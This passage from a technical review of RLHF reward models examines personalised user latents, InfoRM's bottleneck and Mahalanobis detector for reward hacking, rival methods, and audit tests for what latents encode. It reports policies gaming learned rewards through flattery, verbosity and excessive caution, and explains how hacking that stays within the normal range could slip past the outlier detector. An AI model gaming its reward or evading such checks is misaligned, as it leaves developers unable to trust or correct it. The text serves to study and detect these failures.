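If the latent has collapsed, the reward does not depend on z, so the best policy does not either. In the earlier example where 80% of users prefer detailed answers, a collapsed model learns the shared gap of about 1.2 points. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, a policy trained with τ = 0.5 chooses the detailed answer 92% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it almost always chooses the detailed answer, including for the 20% of users who want concise ones.

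An ordinary reward model would treat that minority just as badly, but the developers of the latent model believe they have solved the problem. They may remove a manual setting for answer length because the latent is supposed to handle it, and users who labelled eight pairs at sign-up will assume their labels had some effect. Like the mismatch with the prior, this failure follows from the training objective, but the work on VPL and its variants has not measured it in a language-model policy.

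### How InfoRM detects reward hacking

The evidence on trained policies is much better for latents that describe answers. InfoRM was designed to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without giving better answers.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation where a larger "gold" reward model labelled the training pairs in place of people. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They then trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. With an ordinary reward model, the learned reward kept rising late in training while the gold model's score fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even with the flipped labels.

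The 2025 version added a study of where hacked answers fall in the space of InfoRM's codes. Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and compared the codes of answers before and after reinforcement learning. Hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers, while normal answers stayed among them. The main analysis covered three datasets, and an extended analysis found the same pattern for each model on fifteen.

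The researchers had GPT-4 label which answers were hacked, using a list of known symptoms that included excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text. The finding therefore concerns fairly visible failures. The labels might miss a fluent answer that contains a false claim.

To measure how unusual an answer is, Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance of its code s:

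$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the starting model's answers. The distance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate hacked answers from normal ones. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacking.

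If the starting model's codes are Gaussian with d dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The detector flags an answer when the probability of a distance at least as large as the answer's is below 0.01 under this distribution. For a 128-dimensional code, $D^2$ averages 128 for normal answers and the threshold is about 168. Miao and colleagues call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability and use it to measure how severe the hacking is. It stayed low early in training, then rose sharply with ordinary reward models, and remained lowest with InfoRM. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training.

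The 1% threshold is only nominal, however. Before the test, the researchers apply a mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and they filter the samples to make them approximately Gaussian. If the filter removes the starting model's own outliers, Σ will be too small and the detector will flag more than 1% of normal answers.

The same distance also serves as a penalty. In place of the usual KL term, the policy maximises

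$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(s)\big]$$

where γ sets the penalty's strength. The KL term restricts the probability of each word, whereas this penalty lets the wording change freely as long as the code stays in the normal range.

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of pessimism. If the reward is a weighted sum of the code's dimensions, the comparisons leave a range of plausible weights, and the lowest reward that any of them gives is the fitted reward minus a constant times a Mahalanobis distance. This distance should use the covariance of the difference between the codes of the two answers in a pair. They use the covariance of all the starting model's codes instead, assuming that the two answers are independent, but both answers respond to the same prompt. If the codes vary mainly between prompts in some direction, the comparisons contain little information about that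 direction, and the penalty will be too weak there.

### Win rates

GPT-4 also judged the final policies and was given each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often it preferred the system named first. "KL" means training included the usual KL penalty.

| Comparison | Base model | Helpfulness prompts: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness prompts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary reward | Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9% | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6% |
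| InfoRM against ordinary reward with KL | Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9% | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4% |
| InfoRM against ordinary reward with KL | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7% | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8% |
| InfoRM with latent penalty against InfoRM | Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2% | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3% |
| InfoRM with latent penalty against InfoRM with KL | Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0% | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2% |

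InfoRM has a large advantage on helpfulness. On harmlessness, most of its advantage disappears when the ordinary reward model is used with a KL penalty, and with Qwen2.5-7B the ordinary model wins more often. The latent penalty helps mainly on harmlessness, where Miao and colleagues say that InfoRM alone still shows some hacking.

Accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs would not have predicted these results. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM was right 73.7% of the time and the ordinary reward model 73.6%. InfoRM did better than the ordinary model on some unfamiliar data, scoring 68.7% against 64.9% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

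### What a bottleneck keeps

Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as filtering out information that is irrelevant to human preference. The objective does something narrower. Since the code S depends only on the text X, the chain rule for mutual information gives $I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, so InfoRM's objective equals

$$(1+\beta)\, I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S)$$

It rewards any information about the label Y, whatever the source. If annotators tend to pick longer answers, length is information about the label.

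A stronger penalty (a higher β) does not necessarily remove length from the code. In the simplest case, where everything is linear and Gaussian, the best code is a noisy copy of the score that best predicts the choices. Suppose that score is quality plus half of length. Raising β adds noise to this sum, but the code still weights quality and length two to one until it collapses completely.

Two groups with rival methods have made similar objections. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that general compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed, because its objective does not refer to the biased attribute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) argues that bottleneck methods rely on an implicit notion of relevance and often fail to separate what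 people meant from incidental features.

Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and that the latent penalty shortened them further. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the latent code has discarded information about length, because a policy that changes less in every respect would also write shorter answers.

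Li and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a training set and varied how well it predicted the label. At test time they added it to the rejected answer in each pair. The table gives accuracy on those pairs when 80% of the training data had been altered. DIR, their own method, requires a label for the unwanted attribute and penalises information about it.

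| Where the phrase appeared in training | Ordinary reward | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in rejected answers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Equally in both | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Mostly in preferred answers | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

A model that ignored the phrase would score about the same in every row. InfoRM's accuracy drops by 7.9 points from the top row to the bottom row, compared with 11.0 for the ordinary model and 6.0 for DIR. So InfoRM learns to rely on the phrase when the phrase predicts the label, though less strongly than the ordinary model does.

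In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, the ordinary model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, and InfoRM scored 4.0 points lower.

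This is more resistance than expected from the linear argument. The reason may be that the KL penalty grows with the square of a code's distance from zero, so giving one phrase a large bonus incurs a large penalty.

### Hacks that look normal

The detector can miss hacking that leaves codes within the normal range, which is wide in 128 dimensions. If the policy shifts an answer's code by m standard deviations in one direction, the expected $D^2$ rises from 128 to $128 + m^2$, so it reaches the threshold of 168 only when m is about 6.3. A shift of three standard deviations in the direction that raises the reward would increase the share of flagged answers from 1% to only about 4%. The latent penalty is also weak at first, because the same shift moves the typical distance only from 11.3 to 11.7. These figures assume a Gaussian code without the researchers' extra mapping, which may make the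 detector more sensitive.

A policy can also hack the reward by making a familiar fault more common. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and all of the trained policy's answers do. The outlier measure tests answers one at a time, so it would miss this change, because each flattering answer resembles many that the starting model gave. But the average code would have moved, and a test that compared averages over a thousand answers would probably detect it.

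The detector could miss these cases, and the published results do not show how often they occur. GPT-4 labelled hacks by their conspicuous symptoms, so the labelled hacks may be the ones most likely to produce unusual codes.

### Tests on new tasks

Yang and colleagues trained InfoRM on mathematics, where each final answer can be checked. On pairs like those in training, its average accuracy was 66.1%, slightly below the 67.9% of an ordinary reward model. The gap was much larger after PPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the policy trained on InfoRM solved 24.9% of problems, while the policy trained on the ordinary reward solved 50.1%. The starting model had solved 53.3%.

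During training, InfoRM's predicted reward and the policy's true accuracy diverged sharply. The policy increasingly produced truncated solutions without the required box around the final answer, which the scoring could not parse. Part of the collapse in accuracy was therefore due to formatting, but the policy learned that format from the reward. Yang and colleagues used the settings recommended by InfoRM's designers, and their description of the method includes the bottleneck but doesn't mention the latent penalty. Tuning the settings for mathematics or using the penalty might have prevented the collapse.

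InfoRM did better on dialogue. An AI judge preferred answers from CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' own method, in 45.5% of comparisons with InfoRM, and preferred InfoRM's answers in 16.9%. In comparisons with the ordinary reward model, the judge preferred CausalRM's answers in 54.8% and the ordinary model's in 12.1%. InfoRM therefore came closer to CausalRM than the ordinary model did, which fits the original results.

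Li and colleagues found that training on InfoRM's reward neither improved chat models nor made them collapse. They trained two models with PPO and averaged each model's scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. With InfoRM as the reward, one average stayed at 62.8 and the other fell from 55.7 to 55.3. With DIR as the reward, the averages rose to 66.2 and 59.3.

All of these retests come from people proposing competing methods, who had less reason to tune InfoRM than their own systems. The objection to bottlenecks also partly applies to their alternatives. CausalRM splits the latent into two parts. The first determines the reward, and an adversarial network removes anything that predicts people's choices from the second. If length predicts choices, this pushes it out of the second part, so the latent can encode length only in the first, where it can affect the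 reward.

Duan and colleagues build the reward from non-negative factors, with priors that favour using only a few. They report less reward hacking than with strong baselines, but using few factors doesn't ensure that they are the right ones, and a strong shortcut such as length could easily survive. DIR targets the unwanted attribute directly, which requires someone to know about it in advance.

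### Reward accuracy and generated answers

For user latents, the closest evidence comes from a study that used personalised rewards to generate text without training a policy. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that training a separate policy for every user costs too much, so they steer a fixed language model instead. At each step the program considers the most likely next tokens v and picks the one with the highest value of

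$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and λ sets the influence of the reward. They define policy accuracy as the share of a user's test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher total score under this formula. Reward accuracy uses the reward alone.

They compared personalised methods, including VPL, LoRE and PReF, with user-blind ones, and used Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ in the policy objective) to measure how closely the ranking of methods by reward accuracy matched their ranking by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On TLDR, a dataset of preferences between summaries, it was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. A value of 0.31 means that the two measures order a pair of methods the same way 66% of the time, and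 0.08 means 54%.

These coefficients are imprecise because only eight methods in the TLDR comparison have scores on both measures, and unrelated rankings of eight items often give a τ of 0.3 in either direction. The individual results are more informative. LoRE did well on both measures, with 82.6% reward accuracy and about 81% policy accuracy. VPL had 68.7% reward accuracy but only about 60% policy accuracy, which is below the 62% to 65% that the language models achieved without any reward. This last comparison may be slightly unfair, because the formulas as printed average over tokens for the unguided model but sum over them for the guided one, which favours shorter answers.

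On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. The user-blind reward was 77.9% accurate, compared with 68.4% for VPL's, but VPL had higher policy accuracy with the two smaller language models. With the two larger ones, the user-blind reward had slightly higher policy accuracy.

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title. They compare this title with the author's real one using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the two share. The table gives results for their largest language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how often each reward model scored its own guided titles above unguided ones.

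| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Own titles rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 | – |
| User-blind reward | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRE, alternating updates | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 47.4 | – |
| The same, choosing relevant examples | – | 48.9 | – |

The two versions of LoRE differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, and the less accurate one produced better titles. Across all methods, the correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative for every size of language model. The user-blind reward gave higher scores to the titles produced with it almost every time, although they were barely closer to the real titles. With this model, putting examples of the user's choices in the prompt worked better than using any of the rewards.

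Some of this may come from the steering method. The user-blind reward and LoRE have nearly identical ROUGE-1 scores with all four language models, as one would expect if the reward term were too small to change most token choices. The method also applies the reward to unfinished text, whereas most of these reward models learned from complete answers. GenARM, a user-blind reward designed to score individual tokens, did no better, so unfinished text is unlikely to be the whole problem.

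The benchmark may also leave little room for personalisation. A model given no information about the user can pick the real title 85% of the time, so most of these choices depend on the paper rather than its author's taste. VPL's reward accuracy of 43.6% is worse than guessing, and its ROUGE-1 score has a standard deviation of 14 points across runs, which suggests that training failed in some of them. The results are good evidence that reward accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for guided decoding. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which trains on complete answers and exploits the reward's errors much more.

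## Experiments that show what a latent encodes

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so it helps to check first whether a latent is empty or represents the wrong thing. The tests in this section need only a trained reward model and some held-out users. Each test misses some bad latents, so a team should run several.

These experiments work best if the team plans for them while collecting data. Many users should label some of the same pairs, to show where people disagree. The team should also assign questions to some users at random, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. Asking a sample of users directly what they want helps too.

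### Giving each user someone else's latent

The most useful single test splits each held-out user's choices into a context and a test set. The encoder infers $z_u$ from user u's context. The decoder then predicts u's test choices twice, once with $z_u$ and once with the latent $z_v$ of another user:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c \mid x, z_u) - \log p(c \mid x, z_v)\big]$$

where c is the choice that u made on pair x. If Δ is indistinguishable from zero, the latent does not help to predict this particular person. Unlike the noise in the prior-replacement test, another user's latent is the kind of input that the decoder met in training.

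The result on disputed pairs matters most. If a tenth of pairs are disputed, a latent that raises accuracy on them by 20 points raises overall accuracy by only two. Disputed pairs should be identified from people's labels, because selecting the pairs on which the model's prediction changes with z would leave out every disagreement the model fails to predict. Confidence intervals should come from resampling users, because all the predictions for one user depend on the same latent.

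A random exchange does not expose a latent that encodes a correlate. In the earlier medical example, topic predicts taste correctly for nine in ten users, and everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. Expected accuracy on disputed pairs would be:

| Latent used for the prediction | If z records topic | If z records taste |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 82% | 90% |
| A random user's | 50% | 50% |
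| A random user's, same topic | 82% | 76% |
| A random user's, same taste but other topic | 18% | 90% |

Exchanging latents between random users lowers the reward model's accuracy a lot, whether the latent encodes taste or topic. The two matched exchanges distinguish these cases. If the latent encodes taste, exchanging it between users who share a topic should lower accuracy, and exchanging it between users with the same taste should not. This result rules out only the correlates on which the team matched users. Two users who share a topic may still differ in language or age, which the latent could encode instead of taste.

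### Planting known types

A team can also simulate users with preference types it has chosen, train the model on their choices, and check whether each user's type can be recovered from z. The benchmarks for VPL and SPL already include users with assigned types. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the encoder never receives the type, which is used only to generate choices and check the result.

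The best achievable score is usually below 100%. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on a fifth of pairs, and users follow their type's taste 90% of the time on those pairs. For 17% of users, a context of eight random pairs contains no disputed pair, so any method can only guess their type. Even perfect inference therefore identifies the type of only about 85% of users. A model that reaches 83% is close to ideal, while one that reaches 60% has failed, even though it beats chance.

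The team can make the test more demanding by adding a nuisance variable, such as a writing style that has no effect on choices, and correlating it with user type in the training data but not in the test data. If the latent then recovers the types much less accurately, it was encoding the nuisance. The team can also shrink one type to 2% of users and check whether the model still finds it.

A model that cannot recover two clear-cut types of simulated user is unlikely to recover subtler preferences. Success is less informative, because simulated users choose according to a formula, often the same one that the decoder assumes, and real people don't fall into distinct types.

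### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a known attribute from a representation. For a user latent, the attribute could be a stated preference for short answers. However, a flexible probe may succeed because of its own learning ability rather than because of what the latent encodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation of it. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

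$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Using a smaller hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

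To adapt the control task to user latents, a team can infer several latents per user from separate contexts, give each user a random label, then train the probe on some of the contexts and test it on the rest. High control accuracy means that the probe can identify individual users and memorise their labels, so the real test should use people who were not in the probe's training data. With held-out users, the control task measures only how well a probe can score by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, retrains the probe and repeats this ten times, which is a sensible minimum for a small sample of users.

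Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74% accuracy on the control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This small gap, or selectivity, made it look like the worst probe tested, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper suggests that a representation may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. A latent that identifies users precisely would likewise make random labels easy to learn.

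For preference models, correlates are the larger problem. High selectivity, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, can also come from a correlate. In the medical example, a latent that records only topic predicts a user's taste for caution 90% of the time. Accuracy on random labels is 50%, so selectivity is 40 points even though the latent contains nothing about taste beyond what the topic implies.

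A better control shuffles the real labels within each topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether a hidden state from one step of a model's reasoning will help the model solve the task directly. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperform it. When labels are shuffled within topics, the topic latent scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero. A latent that encoded both topic and taste would score 100% on the real labels and 90% on the shuffled ones.

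### Looking for correlates in z

The team can use the same probes to test directly for unwanted content in z. It labels each context by topic, average answer length, language and style, then tries to predict these labels from z. It should also train a probe on the text of the context pairs, leaving out which answers won. If that probe predicts a user's taste as well as the probe on z does, the information in z may come from the text alone.

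If a probe can predict topic from the latent z, that suggests a fault but does not prove it. Even an exact posterior depends on topic whenever topic helps predict preferences, and the decoder may ignore the part of z that records it. The fault is established if topic is easy to predict from z, taste is not predictable from z among users with the same topic, and the model's predictions change when we swap the latents of users who share a taste but differ in topic. A probe that finds nothing is reassuring only about labeled attributes and the patterns it can detect.

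### What MRMBench measures

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) probed reward models on a large scale. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, a linear classifier receives the reward model's final representation of one answer and predicts the answer's rating. Each dimension has two rating classes in the easy version and three in the hard version.

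The published results don't include a control task, which the easy version needs. The table shows the model with the highest published average and a much smaller one.

| Dimension | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% |
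| Average | 79.6% | 74.4% |

UltraRM-13B's six scores match RM-Gemma-2B's to within a tenth of a point, though in a different order, and five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. Different networks are unlikely to agree so closely unless their probes learned to give every answer the most common label. If so, a probe that ignores its input averages 74.4%, and the best model clearly beats it only on harmlessness. This is an inference from the scores, and it doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' statement that they merged ratings to balance the classes. They report a split of about 42% to 58% for helpfulness, so a constant guess should be right about 58% of the time, not 72%.

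In a separate experiment, they tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a trained policy performs. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each to train a policy with PPO. On every dimension, accuracy on the hard version had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. More data and a larger base model could improve both accuracy and win rate, so the correlation does not show that any particular dimension mattered.

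They also propose finding which dimensions a reward prediction relies on by measuring how far an answer's representation lies from cluster centres computed for each dimension. This distance worked as a filter. When PPO skipped answers far from all the centres, the policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when PPO skipped the same number of answers at random. But the distance does not involve the weights that turn the representation into a reward, so it can show that an answer is unusual but not which of its features determined the score.

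### Moving z in one direction

Probes leave open whether the reward uses what they find. To test this, a team can change z and watch the rewards. It first finds a candidate direction v, for example by subtracting the average latent of users who want blunt answers from that of users who want cautious ones, with topics balanced between the two groups. It then computes, for several values of α,

$$m(\alpha) = r(x, y_1, z + \alpha v) - r(x, y_2, z + \alpha v)$$

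The gap between the two rewards should rise steadily with α on pairs where $y_1$ is more cautious than $y_2$, and stay nearly flat on pairs that are equally cautious but differ in length, formality or correctness. If moving α from −1 to +1 changes the gap by 1.2 points on caution pairs and 0.9 on length pairs, the direction mixes caution with length. The steps should stay within the range of real users, because the decoder extrapolates outside it.

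*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that runs a version of this test on ordinary reward models. The software finds directions in a model's hidden states for six concepts, adds each direction to the state and records the change in reward. In a model called Skywork, the reward changed almost linearly with the amount of each direction added, with slopes between 0.71 and 1.00.

These results show why the experiment needs the pairs that should not change. Adding the "confidence" direction raised the reward, but so did adding "hedging", which means nearly the opposite. The two directions probably share something else that raises the reward. In a separate test on two pairs of texts, Skywork gave the more confident version a lower reward. The slopes are almost exactly proportional to each direction's alignment with the final layer's weights, so the intervention may have added little information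 beyond that alignment.

A direction that passes on both kinds of pair has a specific effect on the reward for those pairs, but it may still affect features that none of the pairs varied.

### Matched pairs that break a correlation

Another approach is to alter one attribute of an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Yang and colleagues did this for mathematics by editing only the final boxed answer in worked solutions. They used 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions from each of seven datasets.

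| Reward model | Reward falls when a right answer becomes wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | −0.48 |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | −0.25 |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | −0.76 |

InfoRM's reward did not decrease for most of the corrupted answers. This is consistent with the collapse of the policy trained with PPO on that reward. InfoRM's accuracy on mathematics pairs was less than two points below the ordinary model's, so the problem was hard to see from accuracy alone.

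Yang and colleagues also tested sensitivity to length by comparing the average rewards of correct solutions grouped by length. The averages varied by 0.03 for CausalRM and by 0.14 for a version with a single latent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edits, because longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

A model asked to change one attribute of free-form text tends to change other things too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mentions a correction from earlier work in which the model rewrites each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the effect of the model's own style.

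For user latents, the team also needs matched users. It should report accuracy separately for each combination of topic and taste, including people who want blunt medical answers. Accuracy below 50% in any group means the latent is causing the decoder to predict those people's preferences wrongly more often than rightly, even if the overall average is high.

### An audit of 19 labelled heads

ArmoRM is a reward model with 19 labelled outputs, or heads, which it combines with weights that depend on the prompt. An informal audit in 2026 tested whether each head predicts human choices. A head passed if it ranked at least 65% of pairs correctly and met two statistical criteria. One head passed on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 17 passed on RewardBench, and 18 were counted as passing on ordinary pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated on five scales.

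The difference is smaller than it looks from those counts. On the Anthropic data, three of the failing heads were right on 57% to 61% of 800 pairs, well above chance. On HelpSteer2, at least four of the heads counted as passing were right less than 65% of the time.

For individual heads, the two answers in the last column differ clearly on the named scale and only slightly on the others.

| Head | Anthropic data | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, pairs that isolate the attribute |
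|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

A verbosity head that ranks 39% of the Anthropic pairs correctly may still be measuring verbosity well, on data where people preferred the shorter answer. Some of those annotators were choosing the less harmful response, which is often a brief refusal. Only the last column comes close to showing whether a head measures its attribute, rather than whether people like that attribute. Five heads share their names with HelpSteer2's scales, so ArmoRM may have learned them from similar ratings, which would make a good result in the last column easier to achieve.

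Pairs that isolate one attribute also show whether the matching head responds most. On the 200 pairs that isolate helpfulness, the instruction-following head was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%. The eight-pair difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the two heads measure separate things.

The audit also used a linear probe to predict each head's score from the model's final hidden state, and the probe succeeded 74% to 92% of the time. It was bound to do well because each score is a linear function of that same hidden state. Trying to validate a user latent by predicting the model's own rewards from z would repeat this mistake.

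When a latent has no labels, researchers must first guess what a dimension means, for example by reading the choices of users with extreme values on it. They must then test the guess on new users and on isolating pairs, because almost any group of extreme users will seem to have something in common.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can suggest guesses about what a latent encodes. It rewrites a network's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most.

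Projects from 2025 apply the method to preference models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, four of its top ten features have names related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". This is encouraging, but the names come from a public catalogue of the language model's features and are only limited evidence of how the preference model uses those features.

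*SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a reward model, then uses them to decide which preference data to corrupt or clean. If retraining on the altered data changes the model's behaviour on safety as expected, that is stronger evidence for the features' labels than reading examples is.

Nadaf's results show why an intervention of this kind is needed. Because the final layer is linear, the reward is exactly the sum of contributions from the network's components. He compared the size of each component's contribution with how much the reward changed when he replaced that component's output with its output for the other answer in the pair. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, while replacing the output of a component in the first layer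 changed the reward by 30 points. Some disagreement is expected because a change in the first layer alters the input to every later layer. He also tested only one pair per category. Still, a large contribution from a feature named "honesty" does not establish that honesty determines the score.

All of this work concerns features of answers. A team could study a user latent in the same way by holding the answer fixed, changing z, and seeing which features gain or lose influence on the reward.

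### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine what the latent represents, two runs with different random seeds should learn equivalent latents. Rotating or rescaling the latent can leave every prediction unchanged, so a team can compare the runs by fitting a linear map from one run's latents to the other's on half of the users and testing it on the rest. With 1,024 dimensions, the half used for fitting needs well over 1,024 users, or the map will fit it perfectly whatever the latents contain.

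Even a linear map may be too strict. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the factors that matter for reward up to any invertible transformation, including curved ones. Comparing rewards avoids the problem. Let $m_u(x)$ be the reward gap that a run predicts for user u on pair x. The personal part of the prediction is

$$\tilde m_u(x) = m_u(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} m_v(x)$$

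where n is the number of users. The correlation of $\tilde m_u(x)$ between two runs, over disputed pairs, does not depend on how either run arranges its latent. Subtracting the average matters, because the part of the reward that everyone shares would otherwise make any two runs look alike.

A low correlation means that the runs have learned different things about the same people, so neither latent should be interpreted. This can happen even when the runs have similar accuracy. In one of Kim and Kim's settings for VPL, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three seeds, while the share of active units averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 7 points. Even when agreement is high, every run may have learned the same correlate. If topic is the easiest pattern in the data, all the seeds will probably find it.

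### Why cluster plots are weak evidence

Papers often plot latents in two dimensions, coloured by user type. Kim and Kim use UMAP and t-SNE plots of this kind to show that VPL's latents collapse and that SPL fixes this. Their measurements of accuracy and active units also support these conclusions.

A cluster plot is computed from the latents without using the reward decoder, so it can show two groups far apart even if the direction separating them has no effect on any reward. The plotting methods also set their distance scale from each point's nearest neighbours, so shrinking every latent by a factor of a thousand would leave the plot essentially unchanged, even if the differences had become too small to affect the reward. SPL's latents on UltraFeedback-P form much clearer clusters than VPL's, yet SPL predicts choices only one to five points better.

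The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two types of user have means of +2 and −2 on one of 1,024 dimensions, and every dimension has a variance of 1 within each type. That one dimension is enough to identify the type of 98% of users. But the average squared distance between two users is 2,048 if they are of the same type and 2,064 if they are not. Squared distances have a standard deviation of about 90, so a method based on nearest neighbours would mix the two types together.

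The colours in a plot of the latents can also mislead. If topic and taste are correlated, the same two clusters will look meaningful whether the plot is coloured by topic or by taste. A team that uses such plots should colour them by topic, length and language as well as by taste, and treat any pattern as a hypothesis to test.

### A worked audit

In this example with invented numbers, a company has a reward model with a 64-dimensional user latent meant to represent whether a user prefers short or detailed answers. The company has 2,000 held-out users, each with eight context pairs and 20 test pairs. Users disagree on a fifth of the pairs. Half of the users ask about cooking and half about programming, and the two preferences are equally common in both groups.

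The first checks look good. Of the 64 dimensions, 59 are active, and a UMAP plot shows two well-separated clusters. The company expected two kinds of user, so the team is inclined to approve the model. Then it runs the other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs, user-blind baseline | 70.8% |
| Accuracy on all pairs, own latent | 71.0% |
| Accuracy on disputed pairs, own latent | 50.6% |
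| Accuracy on disputed pairs, another user's latent | 50.3% |
| Probe for stated taste, chance 50% | 53% |
| Probe for topic, chance 50% | 97% |

On disputed pairs, the difference between using a user's own latent and using another user's is 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.5), so the latent fails the most important test.

Short contexts cannot explain an accuracy of 50.6% on disputed choices. The team found that the tastes users stated on a sign-up form predict these choices with 80% accuracy, so the preference is real. If users follow their stated taste 80% of the time, perfect inference from eight random pairs would identify the taste of about 77% of users and predict 66% of disputed choices correctly.

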